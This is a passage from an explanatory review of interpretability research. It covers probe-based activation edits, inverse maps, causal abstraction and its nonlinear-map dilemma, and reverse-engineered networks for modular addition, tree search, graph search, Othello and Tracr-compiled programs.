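*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) studied how the training environment affects whether edits work. All the models had the same eight-layer transformer design, with about 25 million parameters, and were trained for 780,000 steps. Only the data and the input and output layers differed.

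The four Othello versions differ in two rules. Players either must follow the standard placement rule or may move next to any of their own discs, and trapped discs either flip or keep their colour. With standard placement and no flips, every game fills the same squares with the same colours in a different order.

In the other environment, Rayworld, two discs move at constant speed through a flat space. An observer sends out a fan of rays, and each ray returns the brightness of the nearest disc it hits, or zero if it hits none. The model receives only these brightness values and predicts the next row of them. The probe is used to recover the discs' positions and velocities, eight numbers that never appear in the data. Some versions use fewer rays, and in one version discs disappear from view for several frames.

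Brodjian and colleagues compared three ways of editing an activation z to match a changed state s*, such as a board with one disc flipped or a frame with one disc moved:

- **Pseudoinverse injection:** z* = z + αW⁺(s* − f(z)). Here f is a linear probe and W its weights. The pseudoinverse W⁺ finds the smallest change to z that produces a given change in the probe's reading. With α = 1, the reading matches the target exactly.
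- **Gradient steering:** z ← z − η∇L(f(z), s*), where f is now a nonlinear probe, L its loss and η the step size. This is essentially the method of Li and colleagues, with 100 steps.
- **Inverse map:** z* = g(s*). A small network g learns to predict the activation from the state, using ordinary pairs of the two. The edit discards the old activation at one layer and writes g's prediction in its place.

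None of these methods trains on the outputs that the edits should produce. The researchers scored each edit only on the rays or squares where the correct output changes. If d₀ is the distance from the edited prediction to the original correct output and d₁ is the distance to the new correct output, the edit index is (d₀ − d₁)/(d₀ + d₁). It runs from −1 for no effect to +1 for a perfect edit. They counted an edit as successful if the index reached +0.4 and the error over the whole output fell by at least a quarter.

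The table covers nine of the fourteen combinations of environment and target, each scored on 1,000 edits. Probe skill is the share of a simple guess's error that a linear probe removes, so a perfect probe scores 1. The last three columns give the edit index.

| Environment | Probe skill, raw input | Probe skill, model | Pseudoinverse | Gradient | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
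| Adjacent placement, flips | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Moving discs, 128 rays | 0.305 | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| Moving discs that vanish, 128 rays | 0.216 | 0.907 | +0.02 | −0.09 | +0.51 |
| Moving discs, 8 rays | 0.329 | 0.886 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |
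| Moving discs, 5 rays | 0.277 | 0.850 | +0.14 | −0.10 | +0.81 |
| Moving discs, 5 rays, position in bins | 0.522 | 0.926 | +0.51 | +0.60 | +0.91 |

No intervention method succeeds in either Othello version without flips, although the probes score highest there. With standard placement and no flips, the square determines the colour, so a probe can read the whole board from the move list or from an untrained network. The model does not need to store colour separately, and its training includes no examples of what would be legal if a disc had the other colour. With adjacent placement and no flips, legal moves do depend on colour, but the probe again scores no better on the model's activations than on the raw input.

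Poor training can't explain these failures, because every model closed at least 99% of the gap between a predictor that ignores the history and the best possible one. Retraining each version from two more random starts gave similar results for all the successful editors. The +0.35 for adjacent placement with flips is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 0.245 across training runs.

Brodjian and colleagues also compared edits at different depths. In standard Othello, the pseudoinverse and the inverse map worked best after the fourth and fifth layers and failed from the sixth onward. Late edits had also failed in the earlier eight-layer model.

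### Why an inverse map can succeed where steering fails

For moving discs with continuous positions, both probe-based methods failed in every version, but the inverse map always succeeded. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation contains a picture of the next frame with five rays, and a disc covers ray 2:

(0, 1, 0, 0, 0).

A linear probe with weights (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) reads the disc's position perfectly, because it returns the number of the ray that is lit. To move the disc to ray 4, pseudoinverse injection makes the smallest change that raises the reading from 2 to 4. It adds 2/55 of the weights and gives roughly

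(0.04, 1.07, 0.11, 0.15, 0.18).

The probe's output is now exactly 4, but the picture still shows a disc at ray 2, with a faint haze over the rest. An inverse map trained on pairs of positions and pictures would produce (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), and the model would output the right frame. The direction that best predicts a variable may not be the one along which the model's activations change with it. A failed edit along a probe's direction therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks a usable representation of the variable.

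Brodjian and colleagues found evidence of something similar in the real model. When they passed intermediate activations through the output layer, a rough version of the next frame was visible after the third layer and most of it after the fifth. The inverse map also began to work after the third layer, and its performance levelled off around the fifth. They conclude that the map writes an approximation of this unfinished picture. The example also suggests why steering worked better when the probe predicted bins based on what the observer sees. With one output per ray, the smallest edit would remove the disc at ray 2 and draw one at ray 4.

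An intervention can fail because of the inverse map itself. With adjacent placement and no flips, a map fitted to all stages of the game scored −0.03, but one fitted only to the move where the edit was made scored +0.86. The map fitted to all stages scored +0.88 when the edit swapped the colours of two discs and the resulting board was reachable.

A successful intervention also doesn't prove that the model represents the variable itself. In the five-ray example, the map itself turns a position into a picture, much as a nonlinear probe can compute a label that the model doesn't represent. Brodjian and colleagues accept this, and say the map can control a model from a description of the world that the model may never have learned.

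They attribute the differences to how much each model must keep from the past to predict what comes next. A model needs only the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as possible, which physicists call the causal state. In standard Othello, this may be close to the board. For the moving discs, a cruder summary of recent frames may be enough. To test this, they trained models to predict the next frame from any of several viewpoints, and revealed the viewpoint only after the model had fixed its summary. With eight rays, the pseudoinverse score rose from +0.21 to +0.55 and the gradient score from −0.07 to +0.42. The gains disappeared when the last step could look back at the whole history, as the theory predicts.

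### Carries in a pretrained model

Probe directions can also fail in arithmetic. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied two released versions of the language model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from different stages of training. One was trained on example answers, and the final version was also trained with rewards for answers that a program can check. Dalton gave both versions addition problems and fitted linear probes for the carry into each column.

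At the end of the prompt, the probes predicted the carry correctly about 71% of the time for the earlier version of the model and 74% for the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common label. The carry was only modestly decodable, and the extra training made little difference.

In 24 + 37, the units add up to 11, so a 1 carries into the tens column and the answer is 61. If the model used this carry, removing it should change the answer to 51. Dalton chose problems like this, where switching one carry changes only one digit. The edit was

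h′ = h + (μ − h · u)u,

where u is the probe's direction and μ is the average reading for problems with the opposite carry. On 73 problems that both versions solved, Dalton measured how far the edit moved the model's preference, in log probability, from the original answer to the predicted one. Compared with equally large edits in random directions, the effect was 0.004 for the earlier version and −0.002 for the final one. Both are indistinguishable from zero.

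Dalton also trained a method to find which part of an activation to swap between two problems with opposite carries. On 64 new pairs, the swap gave the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the earlier version and 12.5% for the final one, although the swapped part made up about half of the activation. Copying the activations of eight whole tokens at one layer never gave the complete predicted answer.

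The failed edits rule out one simple account, in which the probe's direction at the tested tokens and layers is the variable that the model uses for the carry. The model may still use carries. Dalton suggests that the information could be spread over several tokens or layers, or stored in a nonlinear form. The model also writes out its working, so it may be able to recover a carry from the text after an edit. And a direction that predicts the carry only 71% to 74% of the time was unlikely to control it well.

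### Matching a network to a whole algorithm

Causal abstraction extends these edits from single variables to a whole algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a graph of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and specifies which part of the network corresponds to each variable. If the network implements the algorithm, changing a variable in the algorithm should have the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding part of the network.

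A common test, the interchange intervention, takes the new value from another run. For the adder, the researcher might run the model on 50 + 20 + 3, copy the activations that supposedly hold the partial sum 70, and insert them while the model processes 24 + 37 + 15. If the model adds from left to right and stores the partial sum there, it should output 70 + 15 = 85. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

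The relevant part of the network need not be a fixed set of neurons. Distributed alignment search, developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, applies a reversible transformation, called an alignment map, to the activation, swaps some of the transformed coordinates between runs, and then transforms the result back. The original version used only linear maps. The method trains the map so that the network's output after a swap matches the output the algorithm predicts. The map is therefore fitted to the same kind of result that later counts as evidence, whereas the Othello edits were not.

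Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They prove that some map then gives a perfect match between a network and any algorithm for the task, provided that five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
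- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition lets the map identify the input from its activation and assign it whatever intermediate value the algorithm requires. After a swap, the third condition lets the map produce an activation that makes the rest of the network give the predicted answer. An adder that works by columns could therefore match the left-to-right algorithm perfectly. The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

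### Maps that do the task for the network

The theorem covers only networks that solve their task, but Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments on networks that don't. In one task, a small network is given two pairs of vectors and has to answer "true" if the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. With their most complex nonlinear map, an untrained network reached an interchange accuracy of over 80% for an algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results. Guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50%.

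The other task uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models learned the task, but nonlinear maps could align the algorithm with models of every size. The match was perfect even for models with random weights, though it was less accurate for the two small trained models that had failed to learn the task.

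An untrained model has no method for finding the right name, so the map must be supplying it. The activations still contain enough information about the sentence for a flexible map to compute the order of the names, and the map can learn which activations make the untrained layers output each name. A powerful probe has the same problem, but the map can also write its result back into the network and produce the right behaviour.

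For the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, the interchange accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout, even before training began. Restricting the map therefore makes the test informative again, but only if the model stores its variables in a form that the restricted map can find. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because a map that is too simple may miss a nonlinear representation, while one that is too flexible can match almost anything. They see no principled way to choose between them.

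In practice, a flexible map doesn't always succeed. Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that first copies one of the four vectors, and its interchange accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map. They attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear maps, since further experiments suggested that the network retained the vector.

Researchers can still check how much of a match comes from the map by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network and to one that fails the task. If the map does equally well on those networks, its success on the working network isn't evidence of how that network computes its answers. They should also measure the network's accuracy without any intervention, because interchange accuracy can be high even when the network can't do the task at all.

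## Reverse-engineered models as a check on probes

Probes and alignment maps can both compute part of a network's task themselves. Researchers can check for this by comparing the results with a mechanism established in some other way. For a few small networks, researchers have worked out much of the mechanism from the weights, attention patterns and targeted edits.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. The model takes a, b and an equals sign as input and predicts the answer. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

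The network treats addition as rotation. Its embedding places each number on several circles, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w is 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind round the circle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the coordinates of a and b according to two trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

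sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The calculation is easier to follow with 12 numbers than with 113. If the numbers are spaced 30° apart on a circle, 10 is at 300° and 5 is at 150°. Their cosines are 0.5 and −0.87, and their sines are −0.87 and 0.5. The first identity gives a cosine of −0.43 + 0.43 = 0, and the second gives a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. These correspond to 90°, the position of 3, which is 10 + 5 modulo 12. The calculation needs no separate step for the remainder because angles repeat every 360°.

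The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the right one. In the example, 3 scores 1, but 2 and 4 score 0.87, so a little noise could change the answer. Adding the scores from a second circle, on which neighbouring numbers are 150° apart, gives 3 a total of 2 and every other number at most 1. The real network uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

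Nanda and colleagues took ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle, from the network's output weights. Along these directions, the predicted waves explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the MLP's activations. The directions were not fitted to labels, so fitting can't explain this match, as it might for a probe. Removing them from the activations raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers. Keeping only these directions halved the original loss.

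A researcher who didn't know this network's mechanism might well have probed for the ordinary sum a + b, or for whether that sum reaches 113. A flexible probe could perhaps decode both, even though neither is a step in the network's method. Hardly anyone would have thought to probe for the values the network does compute, such as cos(2π × 14(a + b)/113).

### Progress before the test score moves

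The network soon got its training pairs right but did badly on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%. This is an example of grokking. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final mechanism, they could look for traces of it earlier in training.

They used two measures. The "restricted loss" measures how well the network does when only the five frequencies are kept in its output. The "excluded loss" measures how well it does on its training pairs when those frequencies are removed. Removing them should barely affect a network that has memorised its answers.

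Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was therefore coming to rely on the circles even for pairs it had already memorised. Test loss dropped suddenly only after that, as the memorised solution disappeared. Nanda and colleagues attribute the disappearance to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training.

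A network that fails on new problems can therefore already contain much of a working method, which qualifies the claim that only a successful model has a method to find. However, the researchers could recognise the partial method only because they had the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes such measures as typically derived from the completed mechanism and then applied to earlier checkpoints. If training had stopped at 9,000 passes, the researchers would have had no successful network from which to learn which five frequencies mattered.

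### Two algorithms on the same circle

Finding the circles is not enough to identify the algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two one-layer networks that add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, while the other gave every position the same fixed weight. Both reached 100% accuracy and placed the numbers on circles, but the network with ordinary attention used the rotation method, which the paper calls the Clock, and the other used a different method, the Pizza.

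The Pizza method starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' points. On the circle of 12, the midpoint for 10 and 5 lies at 225°, at a distance of 0.26 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 450°, or one full turn and 90°, so the answer is again 3. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. To double an angle t, the network can use the approximation

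|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

which needs only absolute values. ReLU units compute these easily, whereas the Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible.

When two numbers lie opposite each other, as 10 and 4 do, their midpoint is useless because it falls on the centre, which has no direction. The Pizza's score for the right answer therefore shrinks by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, while the Clock's doesn't depend on the difference between the numbers. Using several circles makes up for this weakness, because numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. The Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

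Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart. The score of the right answer clearly depended on a − b in the Pizza network but not in the Clock network. They also compared how the output responded to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The two responses were almost identical (99% similarity) in the Pizza network, where only the midpoint matters, but differed (33%) in the Clock network, which multiplies one embedding by the other.

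A probe for a number's position on the circle would succeed on both networks. A probe for the cosine and sine of the sum would also succeed after the MLP, since both methods produce these values there, though the Pizza method produces them more weakly for some pairs. Unlike the two D3 models, these networks differ mainly in how they compute each decodable quantity from the one before it.

Swapping in another number's embedding wouldn't distinguish the methods either, since any accurate network must then give the new sum. Changing an embedding to a value that never occurs in normal use could distinguish them. Suppose the network is adding 10 and 5 modulo 12, and the point for 10 is moved halfway to the centre. An ideal Clock still outputs 3, because it uses only the angle of each point. An ideal Pizza outputs 0, because it uses the midpoint between the two points, which shifts towards the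 point for 5.

Circular methods were in the minority. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed the researchers' strict test for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Even on a task this simple, finding how one network computes the answer does not establish how another does.

### Finding a path through a tree

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) used both probes and interventions on a longer reasoning task. Each problem lists the connections in a random binary tree with 16 nodes, then names a goal leaf and the root. The model has to write the path from the root to the goal. It can't write any notes, so at each fork it has to work out which branch leads to the goal before writing the next node. The six-layer model wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

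The first layer copies the name of each parent node to the position of its child. A linear probe at the child's position identified the connection with an F1 score of 0.11 before this layer and 1.00 after it. Another probe showed that the first layer also copies the goal to the position where the model makes its next prediction. Unlike in the adder, the researchers claim only that the layer copies information, so the probe tests what they claim.

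Each later layer then looks up the parent of the last node found. If the goal is G, its parent C and its grandparent B, layer 2 finds C and layer 3 finds B. Five layers can climb five levels. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that should represent the same thing. They replaced an attention head's output with its output for a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the head passes on only that node, the swap should not hurt performance. The model kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five steps.

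For longer paths, the swaps in the last two layers led to confident mistakes, so another mechanism was also involved. The model also climbs from other nodes in parallel and stores these partial paths at positions whose own tokens it no longer needs, such as commas. It then joins paths that overlap. A linear probe recovered the stored paths with an F1 score of 92.8%. To label the data for this probe, the researchers first had to work out from the attention patterns which path each position should hold, so they had to understand much of the mechanism before they could probe for it.

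They then replaced the stored paths with activations from other trees. This had no effect on problems with up to four steps left, a slight effect at five, and a large one beyond that. The model was using the stored paths where the proposed mechanism required them, but it didn't depend on them entirely. Its last two layers also favour children of the current node that have children of their own. This helps when the goal is far away, because the next step then can't be the end of a branch. The F1 score of probes for the current node's children rose from 0% after layer 4 to 98% after layer 6.

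The same model therefore solves short and long problems differently, and a probe score averaged over all trees would combine the two cases. Brinkmann and colleagues trained the model on connections listed in random order, but they analysed it on lists that run from the ends of the branches up to the root. They report only preliminary signs that it works similarly on other orders.

The model is limited to five levels because it has to work without writing out its steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same kind of task with a transformer that has only one layer but writes out its steps and can feed each one back as input.

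### Searching larger graphs

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Kim and He, 2024) moved from trees, where only one path leads to the goal, to general directed graphs, where routes can split and rejoin. The model receives the connections, a start and a goal, and must name the next point on a route to the goal. In randomly generated graphs, the goal was usually only a step or two away, and models trained on them did badly on longer searches. The researchers therefore built a balanced training set in which the required search depth varied evenly and simple clues didn't give away the answer. A six-layer model trained on this set was nearly perfect on all three kinds of test graph.

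The researchers altered individual attention weights to find which ones affected the answer, then traced what information those weights depended on. They found that the model uses a method they call path merging. For each point in the graph, the model stores a set of other points reachable from it. If 3 is reachable from 1 and 5 from 3, the next layer can merge the sets and record that 5 is reachable from 1. The sets can double in size at every layer, so the depth of the search can grow much faster than the number of layers.

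Saparov and colleagues looked for path merging on 2,000 problems and found it in almost all cases for the trained models, but not in an untrained one. This control addresses the worry that the analysis would find the algorithm in any model. However, the analysis discards operations that don't fit path merging, so it can't rule out other methods, and the researchers accept that the model may use other algorithms or heuristics at the same time.

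The recovered mechanism also explained why a model trained on searches of up to 12 steps managed 13 and 14 steps but no more. The model often merged smaller sets than it could have, and nothing in its training had rewarded the largest possible merge. A probe for reachable points might have shown that the model could search without revealing that it searched less efficiently than the method allows.

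With the model fixed at eight layers, the share of 14 randomly initialized training runs that learned the task became vanishingly small as the graphs grew. Making the model larger had no clear effect on how much training it needed, and letting it write out its search didn't remove the difficulty. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models or different training might succeed. As with the failed adder, a probe that found no reachable sets in one of the failed models would reveal little about how transformers search.

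Some researchers analyse only the training runs that succeed. In *Toward Mechanistic Explanation of Deductive Reasoning in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) trained a two-layer model without MLPs to follow chains of up to five if-then rules and write down each step. Only about 20% of the runs learned the task within 250 passes through the training data. They analysed a few successful models and traced the reasoning to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier copy of a token and retrieve what came after it. Their analysis is a sound basis for explaining those models, but it doesn't show what training usually produces.

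### Othello by local rules

The Othello probes did not show how the model computes the board state. An informal analysis from 2024 suggests that the model applies many local rules in parallel. For example, one neuron in an early layer responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

The rule is sometimes wrong because it fires even if one of those discs already belongs to the player who has just moved, but other neurons can correct it. Suppose four rules affect the disc at D4, with three adding 1 toward "theirs" and one subtracting 1. The total is 2, and a linear probe correctly gives "theirs". The probe reads only the total, which would be the same if the model used a single exact procedure to work out the disc's owner. A model can therefore have an accurate and causally effective board representation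 even if it computes the board with many imperfect rules.

The analysis found similar rules for choosing moves. Othello has 1,036 local patterns of discs that make some move legal. For 75.2% of them, at least one neuron in layers 4 to 6 detected a group of patterns for the same move almost perfectly (F1 score above 0.99). But switching off such neurons one at a time in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5% on average. The researchers called the bag of heuristics their best guess and did not rule out a more compact algorithm running alongside it.

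Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). When they replaced such neurons with their trees, layer by layer, the model still chose legal moves with high accuracy. Replacing the neurons with their average activity reduced accuracy much more.

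A tree can describe a neuron well even if the neuron is only active when a rule applies and the model doesn't use it to apply the rule. Singh and colleagues therefore chose two different patterns that make the same move legal, for example one along a diagonal and one along a row. They switched off the neurons for the diagonal and compared positions where only the diagonal made the move legal with positions where only the row did. The table gives the share of cases in which the move's probability fell below a given fraction of its original value. It leaves out the squares nearest the centre, where the effects were less specific.

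| New probability, relative to the original | Pattern whose neurons were off | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| Below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Below 10% | 34.4% | 7.9% |

The effect is specific. In the first row, it is about ten times as frequent for the targeted pattern as for other patterns. But in roughly two thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability after the neurons for its pattern were removed. Singh and colleagues conclude that there are other mechanisms they have missed. They also cite Maar, who found circuits that carry changes of ownership forward through the game and don't follow such rules.

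Like probes, the trees can use only the features that someone chooses for them. Singh and colleagues described neurons using the owner of each square, the last move and the discs it flipped. A neuron that responds to something else would count as unexplained, and so might one whose rule is too long for a tree of four questions.

### Models compiled from programs

In all these cases, researchers inferred the mechanism from a trained network and could have missed part of it. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) instead built networks from known programs. Their compiler, Tracr, translates programs in RASP, a small language suited to transformer operations, directly into a transformer's weights. The network needs no training, and its designer knows which layer computes each variable and where that layer writes the result.

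One of their programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. In the compiled network, one layer marks each token as x or not, and a later layer averages the marks. Of the residual stream's 14 dimensions, 12 hold the input, one holds the mark, and one holds the fraction.

Probes could mislead in two ways on this network. A linear probe for "is this token an x?" would score 100% before the first layer, because the input already contains the answer, so the score couldn't show which layer computes the mark for x. A nonlinear probe could learn the number of x's so far by multiplying the fraction of x's so far by the position. For example, if half of the first eight tokens are x, the number is 4. The program never computes this number, so a high score wouldn't show that it is a step in the calculation.

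Lindner and colleagues name classifier probes among the methods that such networks could test. A fair test would include both variables that the program computes and variables that it doesn't, and count how often a probe's score distinguishes the two kinds at each layer. It should also include the usual baselines, to see whether they identify the probe's false positives.

But compiled networks are tidier than trained ones. Tracr gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, which makes the variables unusually easy to read. Lindner and colleagues made two of their networks more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary information and stored less important variables in overlapping directions. A probe that fails on an uncompressed compiled network is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere,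 but one that succeeds there may still fail when variables overlap or mechanisms are as mixed as those in the tree and Othello models.
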